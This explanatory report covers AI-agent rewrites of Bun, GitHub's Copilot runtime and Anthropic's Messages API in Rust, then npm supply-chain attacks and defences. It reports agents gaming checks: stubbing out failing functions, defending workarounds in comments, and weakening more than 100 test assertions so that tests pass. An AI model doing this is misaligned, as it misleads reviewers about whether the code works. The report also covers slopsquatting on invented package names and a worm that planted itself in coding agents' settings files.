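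Retraining is easy to underestimate, as Boeing discovered with Ada. In COCOMO, the cost model that the committee used, work by a team with no more than two months' experience of its language and tools costs 1.24 times the normal amount. For a team with six years' experience, the figure is 0.82. If an experienced team changes languages, its costs therefore rise by about half:

*1.24 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 1.51*

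After a year they are still 22% higher than before. The model assumes that people write the code. AI should shrink the penalty for writing it but helps reviewers less, because a reviewer who doesn't know the language can't easily tell whether an agent's explanation of an unfamiliar line is right.

Running two systems at once costs money for as long as the migration lasts, because somebody has to make each urgent repair twice. Faster rewriting shortens this period inside one company, and agents can copy repairs from one version to the other, but agents can't make other people migrate. A Python library author with an excellent agent would still have had to support Python 2 and test every release in both versions until enough users had left Python 2.

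The last difficulty is proving that the program's behaviour hasn't changed. An agent can write thousands of tests, run the old and new programs on the same inputs and report every difference, which is tedious work that people often skimp on. Where a precise specification exists, it may even be able to prove that the two programs agree. But sometimes the old behaviour was a mistake that users have come to depend on. Suppose a program pauses before retrying an upload, and the pause is zero seconds in Python 2 but half a second in Python 3 because the two versions divide integers differently. The programmer presumably wanted half a second, but after ten years without a pause, other parts of the program may rely on an immediate retry. Someone who knows the system has to decide which behaviour to keep.

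## Moving whole programs to Rust with AI in 2026

AI agents have already made rewriting code much less work. In 2026 they moved three large programs to Rust: Bun, which runs JavaScript outside a browser; the runtime that carries out the steps of GitHub's Copilot agent; and Anthropic's Messages API, which other programs use to reach its Claude models. At Bun and Anthropic, agents drafted the new code within days, and most of the remaining time went into making it behave like the old code.

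| | Bun | Copilot runtime | Messages API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript | Python |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | over 800,000 lines of Rust | |
| Time | 11 days until merged | about 14.5 weeks | a week for a first version, months to verify |
| AI bill | about $165,000 | about $120,000 | |
| Main check | existing test suite | tests and human review | comparison on live traffic |
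| Result | less memory, 2–5% faster, 19 known regressions | in production | about 70% less processor time per request |

Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which have a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic sells Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot.

### How 64 agents translated Bun

Zig, like C, leaves programmers to free memory themselves, while JavaScript frees it automatically. Bun has to do both. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), says this mixture caused many of its crashes and memory leaks, though he doesn't blame Zig. For every piece of memory, reviewers had to check where the program freed it, whether it might free it twice, and whether the JavaScript engine could still access it. The team had planned a stricter style guide, but it would have worked only if reviewers enforced it. Rust's compiler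 and automatic memory cleanup prevent many of these mistakes.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long the memory for each field of every data structure had to last and recorded the answers in a table. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

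For each file, one agent wrote the Rust and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw the proposed change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Another agent applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents worked at once in four copies of the codebase.

The first attempts went badly. Agents working in the same copy of the code disrupted one another's unsaved work, so Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs, and some wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and a few hours later the problem was gone. Throughout, he preferred to correct the instructions rather than the code, because a correction by hand would have fixed only one of the 1,448 files.

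Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. On Linux they contain about 1.4 million assertions, which are statements that must be true for a test to pass. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and he checked that the tests were running before merging the new version.

Published accounts differ on the basic numbers, mainly because they count different things. Bun's old Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. The published figure of 960,000 lines probably refers to the Rust code, because it is far above the Zig count and close to the 1,009,272 lines that the merge added. Vanek reports in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline* that the agents took six days to pass 99.8% of the tests. Passing all the tests on every platform and merging the result took 11 days, from May 3 to May 14.

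The agents spent very little of the 11 days on translation. Sumner's hourly record shows that they added nearly 800,000 lines on May 4 alone, and kiriz's *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* dates the whole bulk-drafting phase to May 4 and 5. None of that code worked yet, and the agents spent the remaining days on about 16,000 compiler errors and then on failing tests.

No one could have read all the code in 11 days. At 400 lines an hour, a million lines take about 2,500 hours, or 15 months of full-time work. Even reading around the clock, Sumner could have finished only a tenth. He did read a lot of the code side by side with the Zig, and he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, but the tests were his main reason for believing the program worked.

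He also deliberately separated merging the code from releasing it. In mid-July, two months after the merge, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that Bun 1.4.0, the first Rust version, was still available only as a canary, an early build for people willing to report problems. Claude Code had run on the Rust version since June 17.

### Replacing Copilot's runtime in 128 pieces

Sumner translated everything at once because a gradual migration needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts, and he doubted anyone would enjoy living with it. GitHub instead replaced the Copilot runtime a piece at a time through 128 pull requests and kept publishing releases during the work, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). An interface called N-API let the remaining TypeScript call the finished Rust.

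The gradual approach is easier to oversee. If a release has a fault, the team can look at the few pieces it has just replaced, whereas a fault in Bun could have come from any of a million new lines. But GitHub's pieces were still very large for a code review. Its 800,000 lines were split into 128 pieces, an average of 6,250 lines each, and each would take nearly 16 hours to read. Reading them all within 14.5 weeks would have kept three or four people busy full time. GitHub's staff did review the changes, but unless a small team did nothing else, they must have relied on tests for much of the code.

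Headlines said one engineer migrated the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust using $120,000 in tokens, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub (2026) is more careful in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writing that the work was done "primarily by a single developer" in a few months, and that before agents it would have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). The rest of the team kept adding features to the runtime during the migration.

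The $120,000 covers the model but not the cost of people's time. Having reviewers read every line would have taken 2,000 hours, adding $70,000 at the $35 an hour used in the Pegatron study. American engineers usually cost far more than that.

### Nearly all the tests passed, but most inputs did not match

The Messages API was a harder case, because its tests covered much less of what the old program did. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) contrasts the migration with a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Migrating a large program with thorough tests is similar to solving a Sudoku. With a live service, checking the new code can take longer than writing it, because customers come to depend on quirks that nobody has tested or written down.

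Downie's experience shows how ordinary these quirks are. When he began moving his blogging software to a newer framework in 2017, users' old web addresses, feeds, themes and passwords all had to keep working. His program had about 40,000 lines and a small audience. The Messages API, by contrast, serves Anthropic's customers as well as Anthropic's own apps, and the API's traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026.

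Claude wrote a first version of the API's core in about a week. By April the new service passed about 98% of its tests. But when Anthropic compared it with the old service, their outputs matched on only about a quarter of the inputs.

An audit explained part of the gap. It found more than 100 weakened assertions, which still ran but checked less than they should have. Using the function that calculates the wait before each retry, a weakened assertion might look like this:

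```python
assert next_wait(1) == 30   # original
assert next_wait(1) > 0     # weakened
```

If the new version returned 30,000 because it had switched to milliseconds, the original assertion would fail and the weakened one would pass. An agent told to make a failing test pass can repair the program or weaken the test, which is often easier. A weakened test is hard to notice in a large pull request because it has the same name and passes.

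Weakened tests were probably not the whole explanation. A test usually checks one behaviour, while a real request may depend on dozens at once. If each behaviour is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a request depending on 69 of them comes out right is

*0.98^69 ≈ 0.25*

so a 98% pass rate and a 25% match rate can both be honest measurements of the same program. Real faults aren't independent, however. A single difference that affects three-quarters of requests, such as a missing default setting, would give the same result. It might even be harmless, so the 25% doesn't mean that three-quarters of customers would have received wrong answers.

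### How comparison on live traffic works

Each customer request goes to both the old service and the new one, but only the old service's answers reach customers. A program compares what the two services did and records every difference. Anthropic then had teams of Claude agents trace the differences to their causes and fix them. This comparison technique is older than coding agents (GitHub published a tool for it, Scientist, in 2016), but agents make it practical to investigate thousands of small discrepancies.

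Comparing the Python and Rust versions on customers' own requests finds faults that tests miss. Suppose a service expects a waiting time as the number 30, but some customers have always sent it as text, "30". The Python version may have quietly converted the text. A Rust version that declares the value as a whole number would reject the text, and those customers' programs would stop working. Nobody would have written a test for this, because the documentation never allowed text. The stricter language causes this fault, and the first recorded difference between the two versions would reveal it.

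The old service's output also serves as the expected result, so nobody has to write one that an agent could later weaken. The comparison has to ignore meaningless differences, such as the time of day or a random identifier, so an agent could still weaken it by adding to the list of ignored differences. Each addition deserves the same suspicion as an edited test, and the list is short enough for a person to read.

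The comparison also has to avoid side effects. If both services charge the customer's account, the customer pays twice. Final replies can differ even between two runs of the old service, because an AI model can word its reply differently each time, so it makes more sense to compare what each version prepares to send to the model.

The method's main weakness is that it can miss rare requests. If one request in a million uses an odd feature, there is a 37% chance that none will appear in the first million. A service as busy as Anthropic's handles a million requests quickly, but a company with 10,000 a day would need more than three months. Bun couldn't use the method in this form because it runs on other people's computers. Volunteers who ran its canary build reported what broke, which was a similar but less systematic check.

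Companies that let agents do most of their reviewing have come to rely on differential tests, which give two versions of a program the same input and compare the results. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. He recommends differential tests, along with tests that use the whole product and tests that check a general rule against many inputs. Comparing against an old version is useful only while the old version is right, so differential tests suit migrations much better than new features.

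After months of checking, Anthropic's finished service uses about 70% less processor time per request, so the same computers can handle about 3.3 times as many requests. Traffic that grows 1,800 times in under three years doubles roughly every three months, and at that pace the saving in processor time covers only about five months of growth. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) opens with the contrast between a week of writing and months of testing and human review, which seems the right emphasis for anyone planning a similar project.

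### What the compiler checks after a direct translation

Sumner asked for Rust that looked like a mechanical translation of the Zig, so that Bun would behave as before and the team could still navigate the code. Anyone who knew Bun's Zig can therefore follow its Rust, which is valuable because the Jellyfish data suggest that companies depend heavily on reviewers who already know the code.

The drawback is that the old program passed memory addresses around freely, which Rust permits only inside `unsafe` blocks. In July, Bun had about 13,000 `unsafe` keywords, covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines. Other accounts give 10,428 or 13,044 blocks. Counting keywords gives a higher number than counting blocks because the keyword also marks functions and interfaces, and the code was changing daily. Sumner's figure supports 13,044, but as a count of keywords.

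He says about 4% of Bun's code is unsafe, the same share as in Android's Rust, though his own numbers give 3.5%. The two programs aren't equally safe, because Android's unsafe blocks mostly sit behind small, safe interfaces, while Bun's come from a design that never had such boundaries. Even so, 78% of Bun's unsafe blocks are a single line, which typically calls a C library or uses an address that came from C++.

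Rust marks the risky lines, so reviewers can now search for them, which they couldn't do in Zig. But checking 13,000 lines at five minutes each would take one reviewer more than half a working year, and the fault isn't always on the marked line.

One bug that the reviewing agents caught shows why. Bun uses a C library called libuv to close pipes, which are channels between programs. The library closes a pipe a moment after Bun calls it, then frees the pipe's memory. The translated code compiled, but Rust freed the memory as soon as the surrounding block ended, since nothing in the Rust code still used it. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. Rust's automatic cleanup, a main reason for the migration, caused this bug because the compiler can't track which memory a C library is still using.

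Bun has made little visible progress in removing its unsafe code. Vanek reported about 13,000 unsafe blocks at the merge in May, and Sumner counted about 13,000 unsafe keywords in July. The two counts may not be directly comparable, but a large reduction would have shown. Sumner expects the number to fall after version 1.4 as the team rewrites the code in a more natural Rust style. It will never reach zero, because Bun will keep using the C++ engine that runs its JavaScript. The rewriting will let the compiler check more of the code, but it also has a drawback that Sumner doesn't mention: the code will be less familiar to reviewers as it becomes less like the Zig that the team knows.

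Even if Bun's own code contained no `unsafe`, Bun would still depend on unsafe code written by others. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI scanner to find several memory safety faults in that library. Some could affect a program written entirely in safe Rust. The library's safe interface relies on a lot of unsafe code, some of which wrongly assumed that another function would never fail or that the operating system would behave as expected.

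### What Bun gained and what it broke

The clearest benefit is that the new version leaks less memory. When a program had each version build the same 60-file project 2,000 times, memory use ended at 6,745 MB with the old version and 609 MB with the new one. Sumner's team had tried to fix the leak in Zig but did not trust the fix enough to merge it, because every place that used memory needed its own cleanup instruction, whereas Rust needs only one per type. Part of the improvement came from a better leak detector, which the team could also have built for Zig.

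In all, version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that were present in the last Zig version, ranging from crashes to the wrong colours in help text. It also introduced 19 known regressions, which are faults that the old version did not have, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but mean different things:

```text
Zig:   assert(insertStale(file) == expected)
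Rust:  debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

Zig always runs the call inside the brackets, but Rust removes the whole line, including the call, from release builds. That call tracked changed files, so without it the browser stopped updating properly in some React projects when a developer edited the code. Debug builds still worked. A reviewer comparing the two versions side by side, as Sumner did, could easily approve this line because it looks so similar in both.

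In another regression, Rust limited the harm from an old bug that the translation had made easier to trigger. An agent had left a temporary value in the code that sets the size of Bun's list of file names, which lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to about 270,000. Some real projects exceed that. Just past the limit, a bug carried over from the Zig code accessed one position too far. On Linux and macOS, Bun's Zig version ran without bounds checks and would have written outside its memory. The Rust version stopped with an error instead. Sumner adds that Zig would also have stopped with its safety checks on, as they already were on Windows, so a team could have had this benefit without changing languages.

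### The bugs in Ubuntu's Rust tools

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, provides a cleaner test of what Rust leaves for reviewers to catch. In October 2025 it replaced most of its basic GNU commands, the decades-old C programs that copy files or print the date, with Rust versions that volunteers had written from scratch, not translated with AI. These versions contain much less unsafe code than Bun.

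Their best-known bugs were not memory errors. The new `date` command accepted the option `-r`, which should print when a file last changed, but ignored it and printed the current time. Ubuntu's updater used that option to decide when to check for updates, so some computers stopped checking. In the Rust version of `sudo`, which lets a user run commands as an administrator, a password prompt that timed out could display the part of the password already typed.

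Reviews of the tools before Ubuntu's April 2026 release found a more dangerous kind of fault, called a race. A program checks that a file is harmless and then opens it by name, but between the two steps an attacker replaces the file with a link to something important, such as the list of passwords. Rust stops two threads from changing the same memory at once, but it can't stop other programs from changing files, which the operating system manages. Because of races like these, Ubuntu kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, the commands that copy, move and delete files.

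The GNU tools had such bugs too, and their maintainers fixed them over many years. Each fix is a line or two of C whose purpose may not be obvious. People who rewrite a program from scratch lose the fixes that no test covers. A direct translation like Bun's is safer in this respect because it copies even the lines whose purpose nobody remembers. But it also keeps the most unsafe code, so choosing between the two methods is awkward for a company.

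### Are programming languages now interchangeable?

Mitchell Hashimoto, co-founder of the software company HashiCorp, called Rust "expendable" after Bun's move, in a comment that Willison reposted. He said that languages used to lock a project in, but Bun had shown that it could switch to almost any language within a week or two, and could drop Rust just as quickly.

He is right that the decision has become easier to reverse, but Bun was an unusually good candidate. It had over a million assertions that didn't depend on the language, an owner with access to an unreleased model, and a creator who knew the whole program. The Messages API took months. Easier switching also doesn't make the languages equal. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, argues that language design still matters and that Rust suits agents very well, though this view is to be expected from someone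 who has made his career in language design, including Rust's. Still, if switching is easy, a company has more reason to choose a language for what its checker catches, because it is less tied to the language its programmers started with.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected that passing tests is not enough evidence for a rewrite of this size. *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (akitaonrails, 2026) replied that Sumner had followed a serious procedure, with a porting guide, an analysis of memory and a trial run. This reply answers the charge of carelessness but not Kelley's point about evidence. The 19 regressions got through one of the largest test suites of any such project, and the Messages API was still far from ready at 98%.

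On the other hand, 19 regressions in 535,496 lines is about one for every 28,000 lines, which a human team might be pleased with. The old Zig version had passed the same tests and still contained at least 128 bugs, so the tests were never sufficient evidence for it either. But people had written and read that code over five years, and users had found many of its faults one at a time. A rewrite introduces all its new faults at once, so it needs more evidence at release than a normal update does. Bun supplied some of this evidence after the merge, through 11 rounds of AI security review, months in canary, and a program that continuously feeds its parsers random input. That program had led to about 15 fixes by July, and people review these fixes.

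### What a migration costs now

Anthropic says in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that a million-line migration used to cost $3 million to $4 million and take four years, and now costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bun's migration cost an estimated $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. In 1996, the National Research Council's deliberately low estimate for Ada was $40 a line. But that figure was for a complete job by paid engineers, while Bun's covers only the cost of running the model up to the merge, leaving out Sumner's time, the security reviews, the 19 repairs and whatever the team will spend on removing unsafe code.

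Sumner calculated the $165,000 from Anthropic's public prices, but nobody may have paid that amount, because Anthropic's staff don't pay for their tokens, as Willison pointed out. An outside company would pay full price, including for its false starts, and might not have an expert available to watch 64 agents for 11 days. Sumner estimates that the same work by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, which would cost several times as much. But he says Bun would never have done that, and the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time.

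Lower prices also make more migrations worth doing. Anthropic argues that a team no longer needs an emergency to justify one, and that a year of memory bugs or one persistent delay is enough. Its smaller example is an internal Python tool that took about half an hour to build for all its platforms. The main part of that port used 27 million tokens, a tiny fraction of Bun's total. But if many teams follow this advice, they will produce a lot of new code that nobody has read, for programs whose tests are mostly much weaker than Bun's.

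The price of an AI rewrite doesn't reflect the risk that the model will become unavailable. Gergely Orosz recalls in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that when he met Sumner to discuss the rewrite, the model that had done most of it, Claude Fable, was unavailable because the US government had imposed export controls. Bun had merged its new code by then, but a team that had converted half its program would have had to finish with a different model or maintain both halves until Fable came back.

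## npm and the choice of outside packages

Even a team that reads every line its agents write rarely reads the outside packages its programs depend on. JavaScript programmers get theirs through npm, which is both a package manager and the largest package registry. After worms spread through npm in 2025 and 2026, GitHub, which owns it, changed how people publish and install packages. A reviewer can now learn more about where a package came from, but still has little evidence that its code is good.

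### One added line

Suppose the agent working on the upload app imports a retry package. It adds one line to the app's list of dependencies:

```json
"example-retry": "^2.1.0"
```

npm looks up the name, downloads the package, then downloads the packages it depends on, and so on. The `^` allows any later version below 3.0.0. If `example-retry` needs five packages and each of those needs five more, this line brings in 31 packages. At 300 lines each, they contain 9,300 lines, which would take about 23 hours to read at 400 lines an hour.

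npm also writes a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package and a fingerprint of its contents. It lets a reviewer see all 31 names, but gives her no way to judge them. Looking up the source code on GitHub may not help either. The author uploads a separate archive to npm, and it can contain things the source doesn't. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) lists this difference among the blind spots that attackers use. Nor does a JavaScript package declare what it may access, as a Bosque program does.

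### Packages that do not exist

AI models sometimes recommend packages that nobody has published. An attacker can ask a popular model for code, collect the invented names and register malicious packages under them, a trick called slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured how often this could happen. They gave 16 models programming questions from Stack Overflow and tasks based on popular packages, and collected 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They took package names from the install commands and asked each model which packages its code needed. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were missing from the registries.

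The mistakes were often repeatable, which makes them useful to an attacker. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November:

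| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16 | 5 |
| Invented names, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6–5.0% |
| Invented names, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model) |
| Invented names in Python | 15.8% on average | 4.4–6.0% |
| Invented names in JavaScript | 21.3% on average | 1.7–2.9% |

The open model's improvement is too large to doubt, but the small change among commercial models may not reflect a real difference. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements rather than asking the models for a list. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them. All five models date from March 2026 or earlier.

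Attackers have made little use of the invented names so far. Only 3 of the 536 invented npm names were registered in the following six months, though one of the three contained malware. At these rates, about 6 to 11 of every 1,000 JavaScript answers would include an invented name, and there would be a 3% to 6% chance that someone had registered at least one of those names within six months. That chance assumes attackers pick names at random, but they would presumably choose the common ones. The five models had 104 invented names in common, 16 of them for npm. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware before the registries removed it.

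Churilov did not test agents, which can look up a package before using it. An agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can choose another. But it gets no such error once an attacker has registered the name. For the same reason, Spracklen and colleagues object to checking names against a list of existing packages.

Retrieving information about real packages before the model answers also reduces the number of invented package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieval cut the share of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models, some of them very small. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks invented names while the model is writing them. A reviewer still has to check whether a package that exists is the right one.

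### What failed in Shai-Hulud

Attackers have done far more damage by taking over real packages. On September 14, 2025, GitHub learned of Shai-Hulud, a worm spreading through npm from maintainers' hijacked accounts. According to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025), the attackers added a script to popular packages, and the script ran as soon as anyone installed one. It searched the computer for passwords and access tokens, and the worm used any npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of the victim's packages. GitHub removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm.

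A second wave followed within about two months. It targeted CI systems, where release credentials are often stored, and could destroy data as well as steal it. It also raised each package's version number, so an infected release looked like an ordinary update.

Careful code review would not have stopped either wave, because the malicious code did not have to go through a pull request. The registry accepted any release with a valid token, many tokens stayed valid for a long time, and npm ran every package's install scripts without requiring approval.

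### Publishing from a verified build

Trusted publishing removes the stored publishing token, so a thief who copies the files on a maintainer's laptop won't find one there. The maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow (an automated script on a build service) may release the package. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* explains that when the workflow runs, the build service confirms the workflow's identity to npm, which then issues a short-lived credential.

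PyPI, the Python registry, introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm followed in July 2025. The method also helps people spot suspicious releases. GitHub says that if a package has always used trusted publishing and one release doesn't, people investigate whether an attacker published that release with stolen credentials.

But an attacker who controls the workflow can publish too. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop began with keyv, a storage package with 154 million downloads a week. The attackers compromised its release process and published a malicious version through trusted publishing, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report. The worm went on to publish 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages. It also added itself to the settings files of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to stay on the victim's computer.

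*The npm supply chain in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web tools, says that two of three worm campaigns that year abused trusted publishing. It also says npm revoked every long-lived token in December 2025. That can't be quite right, because GitHub was still phasing out one kind of long-lived token in the summer of 2026.

Staged publishing, which npm added in May 2026, deals with hijacked workflows by requiring a person to approve each release with a second form of identification. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a workflow can stage releases by default but can publish directly only if the maintainer allows it. If the keyv workflow had been allowed only to stage releases, the malicious release would have waited for approval. The maintainer would still have had to notice that something was wrong, and people who approve releases every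 day can start clicking "Approve" out of habit, as code reviewers can.

A maintainer may also have nobody to share the work with. *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), published by Commit, a company that scores packages, found that seven of the ten most-downloaded packages have a single maintainer. If that person is on holiday, a staged release stays unpublished until they return, even if it contains an urgent fix.

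### Signed provenance

When a build service publishes a package, it can produce a signed provenance record of the repository, the exact version of the source and the workflow that built the package. According to Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a Node.js maintainer, anyone can check the signatures with `npm audit signatures`, and npm's website puts a checkmark beside packages that have them.

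Provenance mainly helps reviewers by making the source worth reading. It gives them good evidence that the archive npm installs came from the code on GitHub, when otherwise the two could have little in common. But the source may still be faulty or malicious, and a hijacked workflow can sign a bad release. Provenance also doesn't record whether a person or an agent wrote the code, which would need a separate label.

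*I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026) found that only six of the 50 most-downloaded packages had provenance in spring 2026, and two of those shared a release process. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* (2026) gives a much higher figure for 27 leading packages. If the 27 were the top of the same list, at most six could have had provenance, so the two counts must be based on different lists or tests. Commit also dates trusted publishing on npm to 2023, two years too early, and may have confused it with provenance.

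Lack of support from build services no longer explains much of this, because by April 2026 trusted publishing worked with the services that a large majority of npm publishers use. Companies with private source code still had a reason to hold back, since npm offered no provenance for packages built from private repositories when trusted publishing launched.

### Limits on install scripts

Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm no longer runs a dependency's install scripts unless the project has approved them. It also blocks packages that come from a web address or a Git repository rather than the registry.

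This change helps code reviewers most directly. The command `npm approve-scripts` writes each approval into the project's `package.json` file, and GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) tells teams to commit that file. If an agent adds a package and approves its installation script, the approval appears as a line in the pull request. The reviewer can then ask why, for example, a retry package needs to run a script during installation. An agent can approve a script just to make an error go away, so a team may want a named owner to review changes to the list of approved scripts.

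The block doesn't cover the package's ordinary code, which runs when the app does. Attackers can put malware there instead, although it will spread more slowly and may never affect a build machine that installs packages without running them.

Some packages have good reasons to use install scripts, such as compiling parts written in C. Users of these packages now have to approve the scripts, and some authors have to find another method. Node-RED is a tool for connecting devices and online services. A post on its forum, *A reminder about the turning off of npm install scripts* (2026), urged add-on authors to start looking for alternatives before the change took effect.

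ChainDrop also used an install script and spread four weeks after npm 12 came out. The new default would have blocked that script for anyone who had upgraded and not approved it. Presumably most people had not yet upgraded.

### Waiting periods

Many malicious releases are noticed within a few hours, so a team can avoid them by waiting before it installs new releases. mcollina (2026) says in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn* that a 24-hour delay would have kept out several well-known attacks, including the March 2026 attack on axios, a popular package for making web requests. According to *npm's defaults are bad* (2026), the attackers had prepared by publishing a harmless version of a second package, then a malicious version 18 hours later. A one-day wait would have excluded both versions.

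The delay matters more for agents than for people, because an agent can install a new release within minutes of its publication and without anyone watching. Package managers have adopted it at different speeds:

| Tool | Waiting period | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm, an alternative to npm | 24 hours | Since April 2026 |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update tool | 3 days | Since July 2026 |
| npm | Set by the user, in days | No |

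If a release is a week old, other people have had time to find a problem, but a reviewer can't tell from its age whether anyone has looked. *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that eight malicious npm packages passed 40,000 downloads in 2026 while some of them were missing from security advisories. Waiting a short time before installing a package also does little against slopsquatting, because an attacker can register a package name that an AI model invented and leave it for months.

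Waiting to adopt new versions delays fixes as well as attacks, so Dependabot lets security updates through immediately. PyPI restricts old releases instead, refusing new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to SC Media's *GitHub and PyPI implement new security measures against supply-chain attacks* (2026). Otherwise, an attacker could add a malicious file to an old version that people already trust.

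### Firewalls and approved lists for agents

In October 2026 GitHub released a preview of a package firewall for companies. It sits between the registry and the machines that install packages, which GitHub (2026) says include coding agents. An administrator sets the rules once, so nobody has to rely on each agent's instructions.

*Хотели установить библиотеку — получили червя. GitHub закрывает npm-реестр корпоративным фильтром* (Antipov, 2026) describes the default rules. The firewall blocks packages with a malware warning or a critical known vulnerability, and holds back releases less than a day old. It also compares each release with earlier ones and stops it if it has lost its provenance or gained an install script. A reviewer could make these comparisons by hand but almost never would. Some of the blocked releases will be harmless, so developers can ask for an exception.

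The firewall works only on machines that a company has redirected to it. It covers only npm, and GitHub plans to charge for it after the preview. Because it admits any package that doesn't look bad, it could let through one that an attacker registered two days ago under a newly invented name.

A list of approved packages reverses that rule and allows only packages that somebody has vetted. Since April 2026, companies have been able to set one list of the network addresses that GitHub's coding agent may reach from any of their repositories. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) gives an internal package registry as an example entry. If a company puts only vetted packages in that registry and blocks the public one, a package name that the agent invents will always fail to install.

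An entry on such a list tells a reviewer that a colleague once judged the package acceptable, but not that it suits this app or that anyone has examined the latest version. Somebody also has to keep the list up to date. If the list is strict, agents may write their own replacements for packages that aren't on it. A 40-line retry function is easier to review than 31 packages, but a home-made encryption library would be much worse than an established one.

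### How much npm could change by itself

The Pentagon couldn't make other companies' tools support Ada. GitHub is in a far stronger position, because it owns the registry, npm's install program, Dependabot and the build service that many maintainers use. InfoQ (2026) points out that many of the changes it made between March and July 2026 altered defaults and did not merely add options. How far each one reaches depends on where GitHub made it:

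| Change | Whom it affects |
|---|---|
| Malware scan before release | Everyone who publishes on npm |
| 72-hour lock after a change of email address | Maintainers of high-impact packages |
| Install scripts off | People who have upgraded to npm 12 |
| Three-day wait for updates | Projects that use Dependabot |
| Trusted and staged publishing | Maintainers who choose them |

The scan, which began in July 2026, needs no action from users. A new release typically becomes available about five minutes after its author publishes it, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). Legitimate security packages that resemble malware must include a file explaining what they do.

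The scan can't be very strict, though. People publish more than 30,000 packages on npm a day, and hundreds are malicious. If 300 are malicious and a scanner catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would also flag about 300 harmless packages, so about half its alarms would be false. That is why GitHub has had people confirm detections before it acts. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the scan but doubts that scanning earlier will fix a detector that already let hundreds of malicious packages a day stay online.

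GitHub has been slower to make changes that might break people's programs. pnpm stopped running install scripts in January 2025, 18 months before npm did, according to registry dates checked by blog.stephane-robert.info (2026). npm has many more users to disrupt, and GitHub warned them in an earlier version. GitHub had also hoped that maintainers would adopt trusted publishing voluntarily, until Shai-Hulud led it to push them.

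Around January 2027, npm will stop accepting direct releases from tokens that bypass two-factor authentication, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). ChainDrop spread by publishing with npm tokens it found on victims' machines, so the change should block one of the main ways it spread. Maintainers who automate their releases with such tokens will have to set up trusted publishing or approve each release themselves.

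## The Linux kernel's label for AI-assisted code

Signed package provenance doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the source code. In early 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began asking contributors to disclose AI assistance in a one-line label. By October, only about a tenth of new changes had the label, and leading maintainers had agreed to stop requiring it.

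### What a sign-off promises

Git, the version control system that Linus Torvalds wrote for the kernel in 2005, stores a program's history as a series of commits. Each commit records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who added it to the repository. In the kernel these are often different people, because contributors email patches and maintainers apply them. Git takes both names from the settings on a user's computer and doesn't verify them. The command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line, so someone who finds a fault can usually trace it to a name.

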